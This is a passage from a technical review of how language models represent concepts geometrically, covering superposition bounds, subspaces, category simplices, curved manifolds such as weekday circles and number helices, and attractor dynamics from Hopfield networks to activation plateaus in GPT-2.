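$$d = O_\epsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right)\ \text{is enough, and}\quad d = \Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right)\ \text{is necessary}$$

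where the subscripts mean that the constants depend on ε, and the second bound needs $m$ to be large compared with $k$. Doubling the number of active concepts therefore roughly doubles the dimensions that the clever decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the number for linear probes.

The first of these bounds comes from random directions. Suppose every entry of every vector is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random, and each concept is read with its own vector. If no two directions have a cosine above ε/k, the interference from $k$ active concepts can't exceed ε. The chance that a given pair exceeds this limit shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, and there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so $d = 4k^2\ln m/\epsilon^2$ dimensions suffice. For a million concepts, with ten active at once and an error below 0.5, this is about 22,000 dimensions. A billion concepts would need only 33,000, but a million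 concepts with twenty active at once would need 88,000.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because $b_i$ need not equal $a_i$. The products $b_i\cdot a_j$ form a square table, which should have values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. But the vectors have $d$ coordinates, so the table has rank at most $d$, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table of low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the concepts, which shows that interfering pairs occur throughout the table. A result from graph theory then yields one probe that $2k$ other concepts interfere with. At least $k$ of these shift its reading in the same direction, so a text that expresses those $k$ at full strength produces an error above ε. Adding a constant and a neuron's usual activation function to the probe doesn't help, because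 neither changes the order of the readings.

These guarantees hold even for the worst possible combination of concepts. Typical interference is much smaller because its positive and negative parts partly cancel. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 concepts active at full strength, the errors would usually be around $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx 0.16$. A model that still works well enough with occasional misreadings could therefore store far more concepts than the guarantees cover. But the concepts in a real text aren't a random selection. If concepts that often occur together also have similar directions, their interference adds up instead of cancelling.

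The bounds barely constrain the angles between concepts. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), at 45 degrees. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both perfectly, because each is at right angles to the *other* concept's representation vector. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example in which they add one large common vector to every $a_i$ and a different one to every $b_i$. The representation vectors are then nearly parallel to each other, as are the probe vectors, and each concept's representation vector is almost at right angles to its own probe. The readings are still accurate. Each concept has a single direction, nearly at right angles to those of other concepts, only if all the vectors have lengths close to one. Sparse autoencoders also learn separate vectors for reading and writing each entry, and on this analysis neither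 is the "true" direction.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary that describes activations as sparse sums has no equally good alternative. Suppose the dictionary describes every input with at most $K$ concepts, and the inputs thoroughly cover the combinations of those concepts. Then any different dictionary either needs at least $2K$ concepts for some inputs or is wasteful, meaning that another dictionary is smaller without using more concepts per input, or uses fewer concepts per input without being larger. The theorem assumes that the sparse description exists, and that assumption needs evidence.

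### More than one direction

A concept with several unordered values, such as a person's profession, usually needs more than one direction, so the natural generalisation is a flat subspace. Naowarat and colleagues propose two tests for whether a subspace represents a concept. *Containment* means that a probe can find the concept inside the subspace but not outside it. *Disentanglement* means that the subspace holds no other concept and that removing it leaves other concepts intact.

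The researchers applied the tests to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labeled with 28 professions and two genders. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier gave a gender subspace that preserved all the gender information a probe could find in the full activation, but much of that information was also available outside the subspace. LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, found a different subspace that preserved just as much and left almost none outside it. Gender therefore has several subspaces that pass the usual probing test, and a shape found in one may be absent from another. Some concepts may have no compact subspace. In HuBERT, a model of speech, the researchers could confine information about speech sounds to a subspace, but none of their five methods could do the same for the identity of new speakers.

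Subspaces might also separate tokens by their role in a task. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models prompts with five worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new question. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components and tested whether an answer token's position along each component was a weighted sum of the positions of the question word and the separator (the "A:" before the answer). Along the best three components, this formula typically accounted for 80–99% of the variation, compared with 2% or less when they shuffled the answers. In the space of those three components, question words, separators and answers formed separate clusters.

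The researchers then disturbed the final separator along the best three components, in five middle layers. Three of the four models changed their answer in at least 96% of trials, compared with at most 25% for an equal disturbance along the worst three components. The fourth model, Gemma 3, was less sensitive and changed only 9% of its answers on one task. So the models generally depend on this subspace, but it is less clear that they solve the task there by adding vectors. Predicting an answer's position along a few components doesn't identify the word, and breaking an answer is weaker evidence than changing it to a specific other answer.

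Behaviours that look like a simple switch may take several directions to represent. Researchers first traced refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, to a single direction, but later work describes a cone of directions, the set of all positive mixtures of several vectors.

### Categories as triangles and tetrahedra

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes a flat geometry for categories within categories. Adding the "animal" vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to an activation should make animals more likely without favouring robins over dogs. In the whitened space of the last layer, adding this vector changes the log odds of "robin" over "dog" by $\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(g(\text{robin})-g(\text{dog}))$, where $g$ is a token's whitened output vector, so this product must be zero. The animal vector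 is therefore at right angles to the difference between any two animals' output vectors, and to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal". The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it.

The vectors for several sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that three or four languages of one family also form a triangle or tetrahedron. This shape is roughly at right angles to the direction for the family, and more similar languages are closer together.

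Park and colleagues tested their predictions in Gemma-2B on 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The inner product of the held-out words with this vector matched the prediction on average, while for random words it was near zero. Steering from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs of words did change. The angles between a parent category's vector and the vectors added to it to form its subcategories were close to 90 degrees.

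In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the right angles and simplices would appear almost anywhere. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same pictures. The animal categories formed simplices even in a model with random, untrained output vectors. They also found "joy" at right angles to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

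The mathematics supports them. Whitening pushes the output vectors towards right angles with each other, and would make them exactly perpendicular if the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Suppose it did, and let $p$ be the average of any $n$ of these vectors, each of length one. Let $c$ be the average of any subset of them. Then

$$p\cdot c = \frac1n = p\cdot p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\cdot(c-p)=0$$

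The "child" minus the "parent" is at right angles to the parent for any grouping. Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in $n$ dimensions have cosines of only about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B, so the relation still holds approximately. The simplices are even less informative, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line.

Park and colleagues report two controls that bear on this objection. Golechha and Nandi had raised an earlier version of it, observing that even random concepts can be nearly at right angles. In response, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this control is weak. If $c$ and $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between $c-p$ and $p$ is −0.71 simply because $p$ appears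 in both. In a second, better control, Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words and estimated parent and child from separately chosen samples of words. The right angles remained in the original version but disappeared in the shuffled one, where cosines were around −0.2.

I think the two sides could agree that the right angles carry little information but that the shared component within a category is real.

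 A nonsense category has no common vector that would carry over to words left out of the estimate, whereas the categories from WordNet do.

Nava and Wyart explain this structure by the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text, which alone is enough to produce a hierarchy in the vectors. For the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", let $s_0$ be the similarity of a word's co-occurrence pattern to itself, $s_1$ its similarity to that of its neighbour on the same branch, and $s_2$ its similarity to those of words on the other branch. The variation along the contrast between plants and animals is then proportional to $s_0+s_1-2s_2$, and the variation along the contrast between flowers and trees is proportional to $s_0-s_1$. The first is larger whenever $s_1 > s_2$, so PCA should find the broad division before the finer ones. These contrasts are all at right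 angles to each other.

Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for larger trees and confirmed the order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. We would have no reason to expect this order from random groupings, so the hierarchy is more than an artefact of high dimensions. But word2vec has no layers that could use the hierarchy for reasoning, so finding it in a language model is no evidence that the model has a special mechanism for handling categories.

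### Cheap probes and steering

The subspace view is most useful for explaining why such simple tools work. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of what the model performs. Yet according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, such a probe can separate true statements from false ones across a range of topics and datasets. This is less surprising because each neuron in a feed-forward network begins by computing a weighted sum of the activation, so a later layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, as Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022. A concept stored in a more complicated form would take more steps to use.

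The same design helps to explain steering. Layers add to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at one layer remains available to later layers, and its direct effect on each weighted sum is the same in every context. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, bases them on the observation that many high-level concepts, though not all, are approximately linear.

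However, successful steering with small pushes is only modest evidence that a concept is flat. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so a small push along a direction can work even if the concept follows a curve. Linear steering sometimes fails with larger pushes.

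## Concepts as curved manifolds

Many concepts have values with a natural order or distance between them. Temperatures run from cold to hot, dates wrap around from December to January, and colours vary in both hue and lightness. On the manifold view, the activations for each of these concepts lie along a curve or sheet that matches this structure, just as the activations for weekdays lie on a circle.

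The idea grew out of the manifold hypothesis, described in the review *Representation Learning* (2012), that real data with many dimensions gather near a surface with far fewer. A photograph of a face has millions of pixel values, but photographs of the same face may vary mainly with the angle of the head and the light. PCA finds the best *flat* surface of this kind. Research on concept geometry examines whether a network's activations for a single concept also gather near a surface with few dimensions.

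### Circles, helices and a counting curve

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping sparse autoencoder entries, and the same method revealed other circles. When they rebuilt the activations in layer 7 of GPT-2 small from one group at a time, one group produced a circle of weekdays, another a circle of months and a third a circle of the years of the twentieth century. Weekdays and months also formed circles in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle's radius grew with it, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

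Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and examined the activations after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose almost in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of a number $a$:

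$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. With a single period $T$, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which climbs steadily and completes a turn every $T$ numbers. The component with period 10 encodes the last digit. The component with period 2 has only two positions, one for odd numbers and one for even numbers.

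To test the formula, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 7.2. Inserting the full original activation raised it by 8.3, while using nine principal components raised it by 6.1 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. They found similar helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. But principal components beat the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the formula probably misses part of how the model represents numbers.

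Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by rotating helices, as one would turn the hand of a clock. The underlying identity is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

so a network that has the cosine and sine of two angles can compute those of their sum by multiplying and adding. In support, they found that a helix for the *answer* fits the activation at the last token of the prompt. At some layers of GPT-J, inserting this nine-value helix restored the answer better than 27 principal components did.

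A third shape comes from predicting line breaks. Text in emails and source code often has a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to determine when to start a new line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model put the line breaks in the right places with high probability. It must therefore track the number of characters since the last break.

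Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. Removing this subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Substituting the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. A linear probe had also predicted the count accurately (R² = 0.985). From that result alone, the researchers could easily have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

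*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) reports curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a second dimension. Goodfire describes an unexpected curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire".

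### What the circle adds to the plane

All of these shapes fit inside flat subspaces: two dimensions for a circle, six for the counting curve, and at most nine for the number helix. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. The manifold view still adds information about which states within the subspace occur. For example, a plane allows any combination of two coordinates, but on a circle of radius one, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

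Engels and colleagues based their definition of a truly multi-dimensional concept on this dependence. A concept is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its activations separates them into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. The points of a circle can't be split either way. Real activations meet these conditions only to a degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of dictionary entries from GPT-2 by how irreducible they were. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

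They also tested how Mistral 7B responds to the rest of the plane. In the weekday sums, they moved the layer 5 activation to points at many angles and distances from the centre. The model's answer depended mostly on the angle, which a description of the plane alone would leave out.

### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of what distances on such a curve mean. They define a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, this could be the number of days between them by the shorter way around the year. They then make two assumptions. Each value $z$ has its own direction $\phi(z)$, a unit vector that changes continuously with $z$, and the cosine similarity of nearby values falls smoothly with the distance $d$ between them:

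$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = g(d^2), \qquad g(0)=1,\quad g'(0)<0$$

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for small $d$

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2-2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

The length of each short step along the curve is therefore proportional to the distance between the concept values. Adding up the steps gives their theorem that a path along the manifold is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding path in the concept. The length of the shortest path *along the manifold* between two points thus gives the distance between their concept values, up to a choice of unit.

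A straight line through activation space is about as long as the path along a curved manifold only between close neighbours. If the months were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the straight line from January to February would be 99% as long as the arc between them, but the line from January to July would be only 64% as long.

Modell and colleagues tested this on dates, using an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. For the years, the correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the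 step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

The result for dates is the better test, since the researchers chose the logarithmic scale only after the obvious one had failed. With enough freedom to choose how to measure distance, one could make many curves fit. The colours matched a simple circle of hues only weakly, and the researchers often had to remove by hand links in the network of neighbours that formed shortcuts across the manifold.

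### Waves from word statistics

Modell and colleagues assume that similarity falls with distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the text that models learn from. They start from the same fact that explains the arithmetic of "king" and "queen": the inner products of word vectors approximate

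$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the individual words. Suppose that for the months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how many months apart $i$ and $j$ are. Each row of the table $M$ is then the previous row shifted by one place. Whatever the numbers in such a table, its eigenvectors (the patterns that it only stretches or shrinks) are waves, and they become the principal components of the word vectors.

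The weekdays make a small enough example to work out in full. Let the similarity between two days be $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of days between them by the shorter way around the week. Monday's similarities to the seven days, starting with itself, are

$$1,\ 0.37,\ 0.14,\ 0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.14,\ 0.37$$

For a wave that completes $k$ cycles per week, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{3} e^{-d}\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{7}$$

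This gives 2.11 for $k=0$, 1.31 for $k=1$, 0.65 for $k=2$ and 0.48 for $k=3$. The last three values each occur twice, once for a cosine and once for a sine. The component with $k=0$ is the same for every day, so subtracting the average removes it. If we number the days $x = 0, \dots, 6$, their remaining coordinates are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac27}\left[\sqrt{1.31}\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{7},\ \sqrt{1.31}\sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{7},\ \sqrt{0.65}\cos\tfrac{4\pi x}{7},\ \sqrt{0.65}\sin\tfrac{4\pi x}{7},\ \dots\right]$$

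and so on for $k=3$. The first two coordinates draw a circle with the days in calendar order. The next pair goes up and down twice a week and the last pair three times, and these ripples bend the loop out of the plane of the circle. A flat plot of the first two components would show a perfect circle, though it would contain only 53% of the variation.

Modell and colleagues observed this kind of bending in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where the loops of weekdays and months rise and fall along a third component that the two-dimensional plots by Engels and colleagues left out. The size of the ripples depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. A slower decline than $e^{-d}$ would give a flatter loop.

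The ripples matter most for telling neighbours apart. In the example, the circle accounts for 22% of the squared distance between adjacent days, and the ripples account for the rest. For days on opposite sides of the week, the circle accounts for 75%.

Karkada and colleagues checked for the symmetry in English Wikipedia and found that exponential functions like the one above fit the statistics of months and years well. The predicted curves resembled both the word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Years don't repeat in a cycle as months do, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The actual curve has kinks at the two World Wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the statistics of those years differ from those of other years. For the American states, the main components varied in slow waves across the map.

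The waves also explain why linear probes work well on curved representations. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the year or the latitude even though neither lies along a single direction. The probe for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku could have worked the same way.

Karkada and colleagues reset the statistics for every pair of months to what chance would produce, so that the data no longer showed which months occur near each other. The months still formed a circle in the right order in word vectors of 1,000 dimensions, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" tends to occur near "December", for example, and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but number words did not work. The researchers left "May" out when they computed the components because it is also a verb.

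The proofs cover only word vectors, and the theory usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong, though it gets their relative sizes right. The simplest explanation is that the text produces the circle in both word vectors and transformers, although a transformer could in principle arrive at the same circle for another reason. This would mean that a circle can exist in a model that doesn't use it, which fits GPT-2 well, since it has a weekday circle but fails at weekday sums.

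The two theories are not entirely compatible. If similarity is exactly $e^{-d}$, the squared distance between close neighbours is about $2d$, not a multiple of $d^2$. The curve would then grow longer without limit as more values were added between any two, and the theorem of Modell and colleagues would not apply. In practice this matters little, because a week has only seven days and a model with limited dimensions keeps only the slower waves, which form a smooth curve.

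### Why not a straight line?

The model has to compute the character count, which doesn't correspond to any particular words, so word statistics can't fully explain how it is represented. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve suits this task better than a straight line or a separate direction for each count. If 150 counts lay along a line with enough space between neighbours, the activations for high counts would have to be enormous. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer processes them, which would largely undo such differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve through six dimensions keeps all the activations at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts.

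Representing many counts in so few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity of their activations falls below zero, then rises above it again. Ringing also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled all the others. Projecting vectors that are similar only to their neighbours onto their first few principal components produces it too. So the ringing could come either from the statistics of text or from packing many distinguishable values into a small space.

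The curve also makes comparisons easier. To predict the end of a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the current character count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest just before the line is full. If each quantity were a single number, a head could only multiply the two, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking at the right place. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

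Modell and colleagues point out more generally that curvature lets a later layer compute more functions of $z$ with a weighted sum. If a curve has the coordinates $z$ and $z^2$, a weighted sum of them plus a constant can be any quadratic function of $z$, including one that is high for middling values and low at both ends. If $z$ lay along a straight line, a weighted sum could only rise or fall steadily.

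Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, extend this to concepts whose value is itself a function. Such a *feature field* assigns a number to every point of some space, for example a probability to every day of the week. Their linear field probe gives each point $z$ of that space a vector $\phi(z)$ and reads the field from an activation $x$ as

$$f(z) = \phi(z)\cdot x$$

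They prove that the shape traced by $\phi$ determines which functions an activation can represent in this way. If $\phi$ traces a plain circle, every available function has one peak and one trough. An activation could represent a belief divided between Monday and Thursday, with a peak at each, only if the loop had ripples. They also report evidence that feature fields emerge in transformers.

### Adding up many manifolds

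A sentence about a hot Monday expresses a temperature and a weekday at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues give a general model for such cases, the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i$$

Here $\mathcal M_i$ is the manifold for concept $i$, $m_i$ is a point on it, and $f_i$ maps that point into activation space. The set $S$ contains the concepts that the text expresses, which are few compared with all those the network represents. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out that decoding an activation under this model requires finding both which manifolds are active and where on each of them the activation lies.

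The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin in the direction $a_i$. A point on the ray is $z_i a_i$ with $z_i \ge 0$, so the total is the same weighted sum as in the linear hypothesis, with no negative strengths. A weekday circle of radius $r$ in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ contributes the term $r(\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v)$, where $\theta$ gives the day. Superposition also applies to manifolds. If the subspaces that contain them have more dimensions in total than the activation space, those subspaces must overlap.

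Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word as two manifolds. Near the end of the model, these lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary through their sum can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues used such a boundary to predict real line breaks and scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

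*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studies how models represent what they infer from a series of numbers, tried to combine separate curves for the mean and the spread of the series. It suggests that the two may interact in a way that adding the curves doesn't capture. Bhalla and colleagues present the mixture as a working model and say that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

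*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the tangent space to study how much of a typical activation is curved. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions in which one can start moving without leaving the manifold. At a point on a ray from the origin, the only such direction is along the ray, so the tangent space contains the whole vector from the origin to the point. At a point on a circle centered on the origin, the tangent is at right angles to that vector and contains none of it. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear part and remove much of the curved part.

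They first tried this on a small network they had trained on two tasks: addition modulo 53, which such networks solve with circles, and copying eight independent inputs. Keeping only the tangent part left the copying intact but reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved the addition but badly damaged the copying. They then applied the J-lens, a method that translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely, to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B. Most of the interpretable content was in the tangent part, with exceptions in artificial tasks known to involve curved shapes.

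This suggests that most of the manifolds in the mixture are rays, but the method may overstate their share. If a circle's radius varies with the strength of the concept, the circle becomes a cone, and moving towards or away from the origin stays on the manifold. The tangent space then contains the whole vector, as it does for a ray, even though the vector's direction still varies along a curve. The weekday circles in GPT-2 vary in radius in this way. Mackey and colleagues call the projection a heuristic and say that it isn't guaranteed to catch every curved part.

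### Concepts without a continuum

Some concepts have no continuous range of values for a curve to represent. A text is either in Arabic or not, and there is no obvious path from poodle to beagle through intermediate breeds. Nested categories have distances between them, but these follow the branches of a tree. Modell and colleagues include such cases by allowing a concept to have a single value or a set of separate values, for which their theory predicts separate points. For emotions, it is hard even to define the right distance.

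Weekdays are harder to classify because time is continuous but the days have only seven names. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" to a weekday shifted its activation in layer 30 of Mistral 7B towards the previous day, and adding "very late" shifted it towards the next. This looks like a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size as the clock times did.

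They also moved the activation for the day halfway towards that of a neighbouring day, in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large shift along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it, so uncertainty doesn't fill the gaps between weekdays either.

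This result is consistent with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which requires only that the statistics of the seven words depend on the distance between them. The waves need values only at those seven points. Character counts are also whole numbers, but their curve has no such gaps. Probes for the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are typically off by about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap.

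## Concepts as regions that attract nearby states

On the attractor view, an activation represents Monday if later layers bring it close to other Monday activations, even if it starts some distance away. The idea comes from models of memory in which a damaged pattern settles back into the intact one. Language models don't work quite like that, but their layers often reduce the effect of small changes to an activation, then respond sharply once a change crosses a boundary.

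### Memories as low points

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory that recovers a whole item from a fragment. For example, "& Wannier, (1941)" should bring back the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, and so should a misspelling of the name.

His network has $N$ neurons, each either on ($V_i=1$) or off ($V_i=0$). At random moments, neuron $i$ adds up the signals from the others, $\sum_j T_{ij}V_j$, and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. To store the patterns $V^1, V^2, \dots$, one sets the connections to

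$$T_{ij} = \sum_s (2V_i^s-1)(2V_j^s-1), \qquad T_{ii}=0$$

A connection is positive if its two neurons agree in most of the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. Hopfield then gave every state of the network an energy:

$$E = -\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}T_{ij}V_iV_j, \qquad \Delta E = -\Delta V_i\sum_j T_{ij}V_j$$

The second formula gives the change in energy when neuron $i$ switches. A neuron switches on only if the sum is positive and off only if it is negative, so the energy never rises. The network keeps changing until it reaches a local minimum of the energy, and the storage rule puts local minima at the stored patterns, provided there aren't too many patterns.

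Suppose a network of four neurons stores the single pattern (1, 1, 1, 0). The first three neurons then have connections of +1 with each other and −1 with the fourth. The damaged pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) has an energy of −1. Its third neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2 and switches on, which restores the stored pattern and lowers the energy to −3, and the network then stays in that state.

In simulations with 30 neurons and five memories, the network settled into the nearest memory more than 90% of the time if the starting state differed from that memory in at most five neurons. When they differed in twelve neurons, the success rate was 20%, about twice what chance would give. About a tenth of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A network of *N* neurons could hold roughly 0.15*N* patterns before errors in recall became severe.

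Hopfield contrasted his network with linear networks. A linear network that receives 60% of one input and 40% of another mixes their outputs in the same proportions, but his network would probably produce the first output alone. Similarly, on the subspace view, a point between two concepts partially expresses both, whereas on the attractor view the network moves it to one or the other.

A single function can do the same in one dimension. Repeating $x \to \tanh(2x)$ sends every positive start toward about 0.96 and every negative start toward about −0.96, with the boundary at 0. From 0.1, the values run 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94. Near 0.96 the function's slope is about one-sixth, so each step removes most of a small error. Near 0 the slope is about 2, so each step roughly doubles the distance from the boundary. After five steps, a graph of the final value against the starting value has a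 slope of 32 at 0 and levels off to a plateau on each side.

Some trained networks also behave like this when their output is fed back in as input. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on 500 small photographs until almost no error remained. This made each photograph a fixed point, meaning that $f(x^*)=x^*$. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian (the matrix of the function's slopes) is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The slope of one-sixth in the example above meets the one-dimensional version of this condition. All 500 photographs met the condition, although the training objective did not require it.

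When the researchers fed in damaged photographs and applied the function repeatedly, many returned to the originals, while some badly damaged ones ended at a different but similar photograph. Starting from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, they found no attractors other than the training examples. In a two-dimensional version with six training points, the basins didn't match the regions closest to each point. A nearest-centroid rule would therefore predict some destinations wrongly, so basins can contain information missing from centroids.

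*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to an autoencoder's compressed representation and finds that memorised examples are only one kind of attractor. In large vision models, the researchers started from pure noise and reached attractors that revealed semantic information stored in the weights.

### Plateaus and cliffs in language models

A transformer doesn't send an activation through the same layer repeatedly, and researchers disagree about whether it can have attractors in the strict sense. They look instead for a weaker sign of attraction by shifting an activation and measuring how much of the shift remains after the later layers.

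Superposition is a reason to expect some correction, because interference between concepts can accumulate from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total reaches 3.2 without correction. If each layer first halves the error it receives, the total stays below 0.2.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for this correction in GPT-2 small. They rotated early activations in random directions and measured the effect on the next-token probabilities. With activations from real text, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Activations drawn at random from a normal distribution had no such plateau. When a commenter suggested that plateaus could arise without superposition, Heimersheim agreed that the cause need not be the kind of correction superposition predicts,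 but thought some sort of error correction was still needed to explain the results.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts at the last token, after the first layer. They then ran the remaining layers on 50 evenly spaced points between the two and measured

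$$d(\alpha) = \big\|F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big) - F(A)\big\|, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

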